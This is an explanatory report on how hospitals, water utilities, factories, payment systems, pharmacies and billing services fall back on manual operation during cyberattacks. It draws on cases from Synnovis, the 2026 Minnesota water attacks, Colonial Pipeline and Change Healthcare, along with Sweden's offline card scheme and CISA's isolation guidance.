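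*When all computers shut down* describes an attack that closed every computer system at a university teaching hospital. Births, heart catheterizations (threading a thin tube into the heart) and outpatient visits did not fall, but surgery, emergency visits and the number of occupied beds dropped sharply in the first week. Activity then rose by 30% when the electronic records and laboratory system returned, and by 50% when the image archive returned. Other things were improving at the same time, so the restored systems may not explain the whole increase. Even so, hospitals should probably make the image archive one of the first systems they restore. The study measured how many patients the hospital treated, so it can't show whether their care was as safe as usual.

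### What happens at the hospitals next door

On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit a health system with four hospitals in San Diego County, California, and disrupted its work for four weeks. Michigan Public (2023) identifies the system as Scripps. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compares conditions at two emergency departments in a separate system nearby, where computers were working normally, during the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of the attack and the four weeks after. The figures below combine both departments.

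| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median time in the department for patients who were then admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
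| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The paper's abstract gives 102 stroke alerts during the attack, while its table gives 103. Ambulances normally take stroke patients to three of the four attacked hospitals, so the attack sent those patients to neighboring hospitals rather than causing strokes.

The neighboring departments treated these extra patients about as fast as before. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes during the attack and 19 before it, and the median wait for a clot-dissolving drug was also slightly shorter. Patients with less urgent problems were affected more. The departments had 925 more visits than in the previous four weeks, and 202 more people left before a doctor or other clinician saw them, which is more than one for every five extra visits. Some of those people may have been seriously ill without knowing it.

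About two-thirds of the extra visits came by ambulance, so a neighboring hospital that plans only for a fuller waiting room would be unprepared for most of the extra patients. The bottleneck was hospital beds. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, found that the average number of patients waiting for a bed in the same emergency departments rose from 14.5 to 25, and the number in intensive care from 66.5 to 77.4. Postponing some planned surgery at the neighboring hospitals would probably have helped more than adding chairs or triage nurses, and Dameff and colleagues suggest considering it in a long outage.

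Neighboring hospitals also sent ambulances away more often. Total diversion time in the county rose from a median of 27 hours a day before the attack to 47 during it. The totals exceed 24 hours because several hospitals can divert at once. Cheshire Medical Center is now in a similar position.

The evidence on cardiac arrest is more worrying but much more limited. The two neighboring hospitals handled 38 cardiac arrests during the attack, up from 21 in the four weeks before. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside the hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 afterward. Longer ambulance rides could explain the drop, because cardiac arrest must be treated within minutes. The stroke times don't rule out longer rides, because they start when the patient reaches the hospital. But the researchers didn't have complete ambulance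 times or know how many patients had received CPR from bystanders. With so few patients, chance or a larger share of patients who were unlikely to survive anyway could also explain much of the drop.

Both studies cover one city in one spring, when emergency visits could have been rising for other reasons, including the pandemic. Visits were still higher after the attack than before it. Larger studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) covers California attacks from 2014 to 2020. Eight attacks affected 15 hospitals, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2024). Visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, Healthcare Dive reports. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose for up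 to four weeks, peaking at a little over 7% above normal. This is about half the rise in San Diego, where the attack disrupted hospitals with a quarter of the region's inpatients.

In the Medicare data, neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the economists found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those hospitals. They estimated 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients at hospitals in the same region, with a range from slightly below zero to about 0.4. A small rise is therefore possible, but one as large as in the attacked hospitals is unlikely.

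These results support using nearby hospitals as a fallback for emergency patients, but distance matters a great deal. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), which also uses Medicare data, reports that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals than from urban ones. In the first week, emergency visits fell by 10% at the attacked rural hospitals and by 19% at the urban ones. The rural drop was possibly smaller because many patients had nowhere else to go. A small rural hospital should therefore keep more of its emergency work going on paper than a city hospital, and agree with the ambulance service beforehand which patients can't survive the longer trip.

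### Synnovis

Synnovis runs the laboratories that test blood for several NHS hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Ransomware disabled its systems on June 3, 2024. The hospitals still had their buildings, doctors and nurses, but lost most of their ability to get blood results quickly.

King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', the two worst-affected hospital groups, had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Laboratories elsewhere took on some of the testing for about three months. Family doctors in six boroughs could not order blood tests, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025).

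The official count of harm grew as managers reviewed the reports. In November 2024, Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024) reported 119 cases of harm among 498 incidents, five of them moderate and the rest low, with 91 events still under review. Two months later, Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025) reported NHS data that included two cases of major harm, which the NHS defined as a long-term or permanent effect on the patient or a shorter life. By June 2025, the NHS had confirmed 170 cases among nearly 600 incidents, of which one was severe, 14 were moderate and 155 were low. The number of cases in the most serious category fell from two to one, possibly because reviewers reclassified a patient or because the two counts covered different organizations.

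All of these numbers are probably too low. A delayed test that lets a cancer grow for three months may not look like an incident to anyone. Straw and colleagues found posts, some about other attacks, in which hospital workers said they had not reported problems because they feared for their jobs. They also note that an outage can disable the electronic system staff use to file reports. Hospitals could cheaply solve that last problem by adding a paper incident form to the downtime kit.

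In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the Synnovis attack, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* quotes a spokesperson as saying that investigators found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result." This is unusually good evidence for a single case, because investigators reviewed the patient's care in detail and shared their findings with the family. They did not say that the patient would have lived without the delay, a qualification that later accounts often drop. For example, Cluley (2026) wrote in *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* that the attack had "resulted in the death of a patient."

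A fallback can also spread harm through the blood supply. Without the laboratory system, staff couldn't match donated blood to each patient, so they gave type O, which is safe for nearly everyone. This protected patients in London but used up type O so fast that it contributed to a national shortage. The shortage alert was still in force about four months later, when the laboratories had recovered. A hospital that plans to fall back on type O should ask its blood service how many other hospitals have the same plan, and how long the stock would last if two of them needed it in the same month.

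## Running water, power, fuel and factories by hand

Synnovis's customers lost information about their patients' blood, but an attack on operational technology (OT) can stop a pump or open a breaker, which someone then has to go and operate by hand. At about 12:30 a.m. on Monday, July 27, 2026, the city of Plymouth, Minnesota, lost contact with 14 lift stations, which pump sewage where it can't flow downhill. Pressure sensors at two of the city's water towers also stopped sending readings. Michael Thompson, the public works director, said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that wastewater could have ended up in basements if the lift stations had stopped pumping. Crews disconnected the equipment from outside networks and switched to manual operation.

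### What people do in place of the controller

Normally, a sensor measures the water level in a tower and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC starts a pump when the level falls below one mark and stops it when the level reaches a higher one. An operator can watch this on a screen, perhaps from home.

Manual control bypasses some or all of that chain. Many pumps have a control panel switch marked Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto, the pump follows the PLC, while in Hand it runs until someone turns the switch back. Motor-driven valves often have a handwheel too, though a large valve can take hundreds of turns. At an electrical substation, a crew can close a circuit breaker with a switch or lever on the equipment, usually while talking by radio to a dispatcher who knows whether anyone is working on the line.

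The operator also needs readings. A pressure gauge at the foot of a water tower is enough to track the water level, because every 2.31 feet of water adds one pound per square inch. If the reading drops by four pounds per square inch, the water has fallen about nine feet.

The biggest loss in manual operation is usually remote monitoring. Someone who visits a water tower every four hours doesn't know what happens there between visits. Manual control is also less precise. An automatic controller can change the chlorine dose whenever the flow changes, while a person has to set a rate, test a sample and correct it. Speed matters most in electricity, where protective devices disconnect a short circuit in a fraction of a second. People can't react that fast, so a crew should check that those devices still work before running a substation manually. Hand mode can also bypass the automatic cutoffs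 that keep a pump from running dry or a tower from overflowing.

Some equipment has no manual mode. An installer may have saved the cost of a switch by wiring a pump so that only the PLC can start it. Some chemical processes need corrections faster than a person can make them, and a person doing a welding robot's job would slow the line drastically. In these cases, the fallback has to be isolation, a spare controller with a trusted copy of its program, or a stock of finished product. Old drawings are a poor guide to which equipment can run manually, because electricians change wiring over the years. The reliable test is to turn the switch to Hand on a quiet day, with an operator watching.

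### The July 2026 water attacks

Plymouth was one of more than 30 Minnesota cities whose water systems attackers hit that week. Utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued with the Environmental Protection Agency. The intruders reached PLCs exposed to the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. The US government had not officially named a culprit by mid-August, but its intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

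Reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can endanger health by letting untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI found that the damage depended partly on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the PLC does both. On Monday morning, an operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running. The pump had power, but "there was no controls," Mayor Nate George said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The town asked residents to save water. Nobody lost service because the tower usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

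Staff had the well running again in about an hour and a half, but accounts differ on how they did it. NPR's McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that workers took manual control of the pump, while ASIS International says they isolated the affected system and restored a backup. They may have done both. The difference matters to planners because a town without a good backup would have had only manual control.

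The repair was short, but a week later Braham's plant was still disconnected from the internet, and the town's two-person public works department was running it by hand. Nobody could change the treatment without being "physically there inside the plant," George said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). He said hiring another employee would strain the town's budget.

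Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, had more staff to call on. The city sent extra staff to the towers and lift stations. It restored communications by Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the attack, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Crews were still making manual checks on August 4.

South St. Paul, Maple Plain and St. Cloud also switched to manual operation, according to Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026). Much less is known about how long they operated manually or how many people they used. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to speed up its response.

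These five cities coped well, but they can't show how often manual operation works, because the state treats the names of most of the affected systems as nonpublic (WNOV, 2026). Minnesota officials also said they counted a system as affected if they confirmed malicious activity, whether or not its service suffered, so some of the 30 may never have needed a fallback. A large failure would have been hard to hide, though, because the city would have had to warn its residents. Clayton County, Georgia, which McLaughlin includes in the same wave, briefly told people to boil their water after a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

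On August 1, Michigan reported attacks on nine systems. A state official said that all of them had kept operating safely and that local operators had fixed the problems, but did not say whether any had switched to manual operation. Michigan's reports came later than Minnesota's, but Alpena Township lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems on July 27, the same day as Plymouth. It kept both services running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). In September, Topping (2026) reported in *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems* that Algonac had contained an attack on the modems linking its plant to distant PLCs. The city approved $8,850 for more secure replacements.

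### How many people manual operation takes

The price of Algonac's modems looks small next to the cost of doing without them. Suppose a city has 16 sites to check, as Plymouth did, and each check takes 25 minutes, including the drive:

16 sites × 25 minutes = 400 minutes per round

To visit every site every two hours, the city needs four people on the road at all times (400 ÷ 120 = 3.3, rounded up). That is 96 staff hours a day, or 12 eight-hour shifts. If each person works five days in seven, the rota needs about 17 people. At $40 an hour, wages come to $3,840 a day, so Algonac's $8,850 would last a little over two days.

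If the sites can go eight hours between visits, one person at a time can cover them all, and the rota needs about four people. How long a site can be left depends on its storage. A lift station collects sewage in an underground chamber, and a larger chamber takes longer to overflow. A water tower holding two days' supply gives a town far more time than one holding six hours' supply. A utility that can't afford more staff may therefore be able to get the same protection by buying a bigger tank, which also helps in a power cut.

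The calculation assumes that the pumps keep running between visits on a simple local control, such as a float that switches the pump on when the water rises. If someone has to start and stop each pump, they must stay with it or return before the chamber fills, and the rota gets much longer.

Some operators avoid the problem by never automating. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. His system presumably needs more visits normally, but an attack of this kind would change little about how it runs. This choice suits a small, compact system with a steady workforce. A city with dozens of remote sites could probably not find enough staff to run this way.

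### Planning to run cut off for weeks or months

Staff at Plymouth and Braham lost control of equipment because it was reachable from outside. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a program that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to cut such outside connections and keep running without them. Operators should plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet and suppliers are unreliable and attackers may already have a foothold in their operational technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience* (2026). The law firm says the program isn't binding but expects it to come up in later lawsuits and insurance disputes.

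CISA says operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months," according to Cybersecurity Dive. Isolation is the first choice because an isolated plant can still use its PLCs and control room. CISA also wants operators to practice manual operation in case isolation fails and the equipment stops working. A plant that has prepared only for isolation has no fallback if an attacker has already changed the programs in its controllers.

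On July 28, the day after the attack on Plymouth, CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint guidance, which Australia's cyber agency had led. The agency gave advanced AI as one of its reasons for concern in the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*. The guidance itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), sets out six steps:

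1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the service.
2. Identify critical customers and set a delivery target based on their needs.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and the places where staff could cut it.
5. Build the separation and the cut-off points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

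#### Critical customers and delivery targets

Critical customers are other essential services that depend on the operator, such as military bases and lifeline services. The delivery target is a number, such as megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day. It is like a minimum service level, but it is based on what the most important customers need. A utility that reads this narrowly could plan for the hospital and the army base but not for homes. A water utility should also set a target for households, which need water to drink and to flush toilets.

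The target decides how much staff time isolation or manual work will take. Suppose a town of 1,700 people uses 100 gallons per person per day, and its well delivers 300 gallons a minute:

1,700 people × 100 gallons = 170,000 gallons a day

170,000 gallons ÷ 300 gallons a minute = 567 minutes, or about 9.4 hours of pumping a day

If someone has to be there whenever the pump runs, pumping takes 66 hours of staff time a week. Two employees working 40 hours each would have 14 hours left between them for sewage, repairs and everything else. If residents cut their use to 60 gallons each, the pump runs 5.7 hours a day, or 40 hours a week, which one employee could cover in a full week. An appeal to save water, like the one Braham made, can reduce the work as well as protect the tower.

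Running for months also takes supplies. Treating those 102,000 gallons with two milligrams of chlorine per liter uses about 1.7 pounds of chlorine a day, so two months' supply is about 100 gallons of strong liquid bleach. That is easy to store, but bleach weakens over weeks, faster in a warm room, so the town would have to rotate its stock and test the water to check that the dose still works. The guidance warns that in a crisis operators will compete for chemicals, fuel, outside technicians and incident responders.

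#### Dependencies on office systems and vendors

A control room that looks independent may still need the office network. The guidance lists services that the two often share, including login servers, the service that turns computer names into network addresses, time signals, security certificates, backups, and physical computers that run several systems side by side. It tells operators to give the OT its own versions of these services. It also says that nobody should be able to control backup generators from a less critical network.

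In the guidance, physical separation means that vital systems share no working equipment with other networks, while isolation means being able to disconnect and keep running. A plant whose OT runs through the office's network switches can't isolate itself by pulling one cable, because the OT needs that connection to work. It has to build the separation first, which takes time and money.

Vendors are the other common obstacle. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA drew attention to contracts and licensing. For example, a vendor may monitor a machine remotely under a service agreement, or a control program may need to check its license. Operators should settle in advance whether cutting the link breaks the contract, and find out whether the vendor promises them priority help and how to reach it without email or the usual phones.

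Isolation is harder for utilities spread over a wide area. For many water utilities, completely isolating every site isn't feasible, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water industry's threat-sharing group. Their pumps and towers may be miles apart and connected over a phone company's network. The guidance advises these operators to treat that network as hostile and put a dedicated encryption device at each end. If they still have to cut the link, they must go back to sending people out in trucks, as Plymouth did.

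#### Cutting the links in stages

The guidance recommends isolating systems in stages as the threat grows, and gives the example of a fictional power transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers from the OT, then remote access from its own offices, and then every link between office systems and OT. Next it cuts the less important links to other operators' OT, and finally it isolates the vital systems completely. Managers decide beforehand what will trigger each stage. Full isolation is still the goal, because an intruder already in the OT can use any link that remains. Operators should test all their vital systems together, since isolating one at a time can hide a dependency between them.

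The risks of isolation grow with time. Software goes without security fixes, and outside specialists see less of what is happening. Staff carry data in and out on portable drives, and the machine that scans the drives for malware may miss its own updates. A data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, can keep some information moving, but the guidance recommends getting expert advice because a badly installed one can disrupt the equipment. CISA recommends "weeks to months" as a planning target, but the Minnesota cities are known to have worked by hand for only days or a little over a week, so their experience is little help in judging what a third month would be like.

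### Four earlier cases

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, flooded a call center with calls, and overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't reclose the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand while the attackers were still in the companies' networks, restoring power within one to six hours.

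Remote control took far longer to return, and staff were still working some breakers by hand more than two months later. The companies delivered electricity locally and didn't have to balance supply and demand for the whole country. That job needs continual adjustment, and the attack didn't disrupt it. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that people can reconnect local supply by hand, but weak evidence that they could run a national grid that way.

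Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with 35,000 employees, on March 19, 2019. Its power plants and alumina refining ran normally, and its smelters kept going with more manual work. The plants that press aluminum into shapes such as window frames were running at about half their usual capacity two days later, and at 70% to 80% after a week. One unit, which makes parts for buildings, was still almost at a standstill then.

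The difference probably comes from what staff at each plant need to know. A smelter makes much the same metal all day, and its staff have a strong reason to know how to keep it going, because the metal can harden in the equipment within hours if the power stops. A pressing plant makes thousands of shapes to order, so its machines may work, but without the order system nobody knows which shape to press next, in what alloy or for whom.

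Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down in 2021 even though its controls were working. An employee found a ransom note at about 5 a.m. on May 7, and a little over an hour later the company had shut down the whole pipeline. The attackers had encrypted office computers but not the pipeline's controls. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress that the company stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the controls. Press reports suggested that it was also worried about billing. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom and restarted the pipeline on May 12, after drivers had emptied thousands of filling stations.

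If Colonial's office systems and OT had been separate, and the company had known it, it might not have had to stop. It did run one stretch, from North Carolina to Maryland, under manual control while fuel stocks lasted. Running thousands of miles of pipeline by hand is much harder, because staff at widely spaced pumping stations have to raise and lower the pressure together, and a sudden surge can damage the pipe. In 2022, the US pipeline regulator proposed nearly $1 million in penalties, partly because it thought the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart.

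Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Production stopped in Britain and abroad for about five weeks and restarted in stages from October 8. Output didn't return to normal until the middle of November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers.

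### What manual work depended on

Crews in Ukraine could restore power by hand because their substations had breakers that could be closed on the spot. Commentators at the time pointed out that some more modern grids might have had more trouble. But older equipment has disadvantages too, and the FBI warns that attackers routinely target devices whose makers no longer issue security fixes. The lever on the breaker helped in Ukraine, and buyers can ask for one on new equipment. That would be much cheaper than adding a manual switch to a sealed panel ten years later. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, has urged Congress to spend some of its cybersecurity grants on manual controls and physical safety mechanisms for water plants, according to ASIS International.

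At some Norsk Hydro plants, long-retired workers who remembered the old manual methods came back to help run the lines. This arrangement is fragile, because manual skill disappears as people leave, and the retirees get older every year. A company that relies on them should at least keep their phone numbers on paper and check that its insurance covers them on the factory floor. At Braham, by contrast, the only reserves were two people who already had full-time jobs. If one had been on vacation that week, the other would have run the plant alone.

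Local knowledge is harder to bring in from outside. Someone has to know which lift station floods first, which valve sticks, and how the tower normally behaves on a Monday morning. Braham's operator noticed a problem without any alarm about an attack. Contractors can fill some of the gaps, but the FBI found that several victims had similar network setups from outside firms, which may have let attackers repeat a break-in. A firm that set up 20 towns' equipment the same way could have to help all 20 at once. Each town therefore needs its own drawings, its own passwords and at least one employee who can work without the contractor.

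Factories also need printed orders. A pressing plant that prints its order list every evening, with the shape, alloy, quantity and customer for each job, can keep its machines running for days after the computers fail. The list costs almost nothing and is most useful when orders are large and involve few steps.

A car plant has too many parts to track on paper. Suppose a factory builds 1,000 cars a day and each car needs 2,000 parts to reach the line at the right moment. That takes two million entries a day, or 40,000 pages at 50 lines a page, and the list is wrong as soon as one delivery is late. Stopping production may be the only realistic choice, and waiting a month for a new car does nobody serious harm.

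When a cyberattack stops a carmaker's production, the harm falls on suppliers who have wages to pay and no orders, and on garages waiting for spare parts. While its lines were still down in September 2025, Jaguar Land Rover worked to clear its backlog of supplier payments and restart its parts warehouse. A carmaker's minimum service level may therefore be paying suppliers and shipping parts rather than building cars. That could require a printed list of what the company owes each supplier, a bank that will pay from that list, and enough warehouse staff to find parts without scanners.

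## Keeping payments, pharmacies, public offices and airports working

A carmaker can stop its lines for a month as long as somebody keeps paying its suppliers, but payments also depend on computers, as do filling a prescription, registering a car and boarding a plane. Clerks can do most of the physical work in these services by hand, but they can't work out for themselves what another organization would tell them, such as whether a customer has money in the bank or whether an insurer will cover a drug. The fallback is usually to go ahead without the answer, and somebody has to bear the loss if the answer would have been no.

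### How a shop takes a card without a connection

On a normal day, a shop gets its answer within seconds:

1. The chip on the customer's card creates a code for this one purchase, and the shop's terminal reads it.
2. The terminal sends the code, the card number and the amount to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop.
3. The acquirer passes them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card.
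4. The issuer checks the code, the balance and any signs of fraud, and approves or declines the purchase.
5. The answer comes back along the same route.

The money from a card payment moves after the sale, often a day or more later. An outage at any of the companies handling the payment, or on the lines between them, can leave the terminal without a response.

A card's chip can approve a payment offline. The customer inserts the card and types the PIN, and the terminal checks the PIN against the chip before requesting approval from the card, according to Adyen's *Offline payments*, a merchant guide from the Dutch payment company. The terminal saves the payment and sends it to the acquirer once the connection is back. The issuer takes the money from the customer's account only after that, according to *Offline payments* by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank.

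The chip can't check the account, so the card companies set two limits in advance. The floor limit is the largest single purchase a shop can accept offline. The offline limit is the total the customer can spend before the card has to go online again.

Suppose a card has an offline limit of 3,000 Swedish kronor (SEK) and its owner has SEK 500 in the bank. The chip approves SEK 1,200 of groceries and SEK 900 of fuel. It then refuses a SEK 1,000 purchase at a pharmacy, because only SEK 900 of the limit is left. When the terminals reconnect, the bank has SEK 2,100 to collect from an account that holds SEK 500.

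In Sweden, the bank bears that loss for purchases up to the floor limit, under the agreement described in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025). The bank has in effect lent the customer SEK 1,600. The agreement therefore excludes most people under 18, because banks don't let them overdraw.

Shops can also use a riskier method called store-and-forward, in which the terminal accepts the card without any check and asks the issuer for approval later. Adyen reports that issuers approve 95% of these payments in some industries and several percentage points more in others. Losing 5% of a day's sales would more than wipe out the day's profit for a grocer with a 3% profit margin, although some refused payments go through on a later attempt.

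Under Adyen's guide, merchants are fully liable for failed payments of both types. That seems to contradict the Swedish agreement, which Adyen has joined. The most likely explanation is that the guide is for merchants worldwide, while the Swedish rule covers only chip-approved purchases in certain shops. A shop should get its acquirer to confirm in writing who pays when a payment fails.

Plans for taking card payments offline should also cover which failures the method survives. Adyen's store-and-forward, which saves payments to process later, doesn't work when Adyen's own platform is down. A terminal that receives each sale through the cloud can do little offline, because the amount never reaches it. Some small businesses use a phone as their terminal, which can store payments for 24 hours. But restarting the phone offline stops it from taking any more payments, and deleting the payment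 app erases those already stored. Someone trying to fix a frozen phone could easily do either.

### Where Sweden's offline cards stand

Offline approval is an old feature that the card companies had largely switched off. In October 2019, Visa stopped merchants without special agreements from taking its cards offline, according to Nets' *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023). In a survey for the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*, only 10% of companies, and 29% of those selling essential goods, said they could take cards offline. Some of the others may not have known whether their terminals could do it.

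The Riksbank started talks with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers in autumn 2024. In their agreement of October 2025, the participants promised only to "strive" for a floor limit (the largest payment accepted without online authorisation) of at least SEK 2,000, the local equivalent of a €200 standard used elsewhere. They made the same promise for two other goals: the offline limit on new cards should cover about a week of a household's essential purchases, and shops should be able to store seven days of payments. Denmark also relies on a voluntary agreement, while Estonia and Latvia have used legislation, according to the Riksbank's 2025 report.

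Sweden's offline card payment scheme took effect on July 1, 2026, and covers food, medicines and fuel at staffed filling stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Seven card issuers, both major card networks, four acquirers and the main grocery and pharmacy chains have joined. Most cards those issuers provide to adults work offline, though the banks are still supposed to update or replace older cards with lower limits.

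To pay by card offline, customers need the physical card and its PIN. Tapping a card or phone doesn't work, and 18% of people used a phone for their latest purchase in a shop. Swish, a Swedish app for sending money from a phone, needs a connection. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* calls an offline version a priority, and the central bank is studying its feasibility with Swish's owners. New rules for companies that are important to payments are due on January 1, 2027.

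Habbe (2026), in *Betalkortet försvinner*, reports that the Riksbank also advises households to hold cards from two networks. Two Visa cards give less protection, because a fault at Visa could stop both.

The scheme doesn't seem to have faced a long national outage yet. It is designed for lost communications and works only if the shop can still ring up a sale. In July 2021, ransomware that arrived through a supplier's software disabled the tills at Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, and Coop closed most of its roughly 800 stores, which offline card payments would not have prevented. To keep trading when its own tills are attacked, a shop needs printed prices, a calculator and a terminal that works without the till.

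### What cash needs to serve as a reserve

Cash needs no approval, so nobody has to risk accepting a payment without it. On April 28, 2025, a power failure not caused by an attack blacked out Spain and Portugal. Card spending in the affected areas fell by about 41% to 42%, and many cash machines stopped working, according to the ECB, the eurozone's central bank. People could still spend the notes they had. In an earlier ECB survey, about 39% of Spaniards said they kept some cash at home as a precaution.

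Cash machines are a poor emergency supply even when they have power. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey, 5% of Swedes had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop. If every card and app stopped working, shops would need to take about 20 times as many cash payments as usual, and banks and transport companies don't keep enough staff or vehicles to supply that much cash. People would mostly have to rely on the cash they already have. The Riksbank suggests about SEK 1,000 per adult, in mixed denominations, and about eight in ten people say they have some cash at home.

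Banknotes get back to people only if someone keeps moving them between shops, banks and cash machines. In mid-2025, Bankomat, which runs the Swedish banks' cash machines, began filling them itself instead of using a contractor. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few that worked.

The banks still met their legal target, so a planner who relied on that measure would have seen no shortage. The target is for 99.7% of the population to live within 25 kilometers of a place to withdraw cash. The banks met it partly by counting ICA supermarkets, which made up 41% of withdrawal points in December. The Riksbank points out that only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the till has enough in it.

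Shops need change as well. If 50 customers each pay for SEK 150 of groceries with a SEK 500 note, the shop hands out SEK 17,500 in change. Swedish shops can't get coins or small notes from cash machines. They also can't easily deposit the cash they take, because deposit machines accept only about SEK 500 to SEK 1,000 a day and no coins. These obstacles help explain why many shops have stopped accepting cash. About one in three Swedes who wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused, and the government has proposed requiring grocers and pharmacies to accept it.

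The Riksbank asks people to use cash regularly so that the cash system survives for emergencies. Regular use would help even if it only kept cashiers in practice at counting change.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes messages between US health insurers and healthcare providers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals still affected by Change hack, AHA says*. Pharmacies use it to check whether an insurer will pay for a drug and how much the patient owes. It is also a clearinghouse, which checks bills from clinics and hospitals and forwards them to insurers. Ransomware hit the company on February 21, 2024, and it took its systems offline.

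Pharmacists still had the drugs, but many couldn't get insurers' responses to claims. Some phoned insurers, estimated the patient's share and held the bill to send later. Others asked patients to pay the full price and claim it back, which worked for a cheap antibiotic but not for a drug costing hundreds of dollars. Drugmakers' discount cards also stopped working for many patients. Military pharmacies filled prescriptions by hand, urgent ones first.

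UnitedHealth's own drug-insurance arm said it would reimburse pharmacies that had dispensed drugs in good faith, believing they were covered. This was the pharmacy version of a floor limit. A pharmacist who knows that the insurer will absorb the loss from an honest mistake can hand over the medicine instead of sending the patient home. Insurers could write that promise into their contracts before an attack. The pharmacy network was largely working again by March 7, about two weeks after the attack.

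Billing took much longer. Clinic staff checked patients' insurance by phone, faxed requests for treatment approval, and typed claims one at a time into insurers' websites. At eight minutes a claim, a clinic with 40 patients a day would need more than five hours of typing. A hospital sending 2,000 claims a day would need 267 hours of typing, which would take about 36 extra people.

Paper claims were no quicker. One doctor complained to the American Medical Association (2024) that some insurers wouldn't take them at all. Medicare told its contractors to accept them, but its normal rules don't let it pay a paper claim until the 29th day after it arrives, or the 14th day for an electronic claim. If a clinic mailed its first paper claims a week into the outage and they arrived on day 10, Medicare couldn't pay them before day 39. Payments for the clinic's last electronic claims would have run out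 around day 14, leaving it without Medicare money for more than three weeks.

Two-thirds of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse, according to Fierce Healthcare. Each clinic or hospital had to register again with each insurer through the new company, then connect its billing software and test it, while thousands of others were trying to do the same. Some insurers took electronic claims only through Change, so a hospital that switched could still be unable to send them claims electronically. Of the hospitals surveyed, 81% found their workarounds only somewhat successful.

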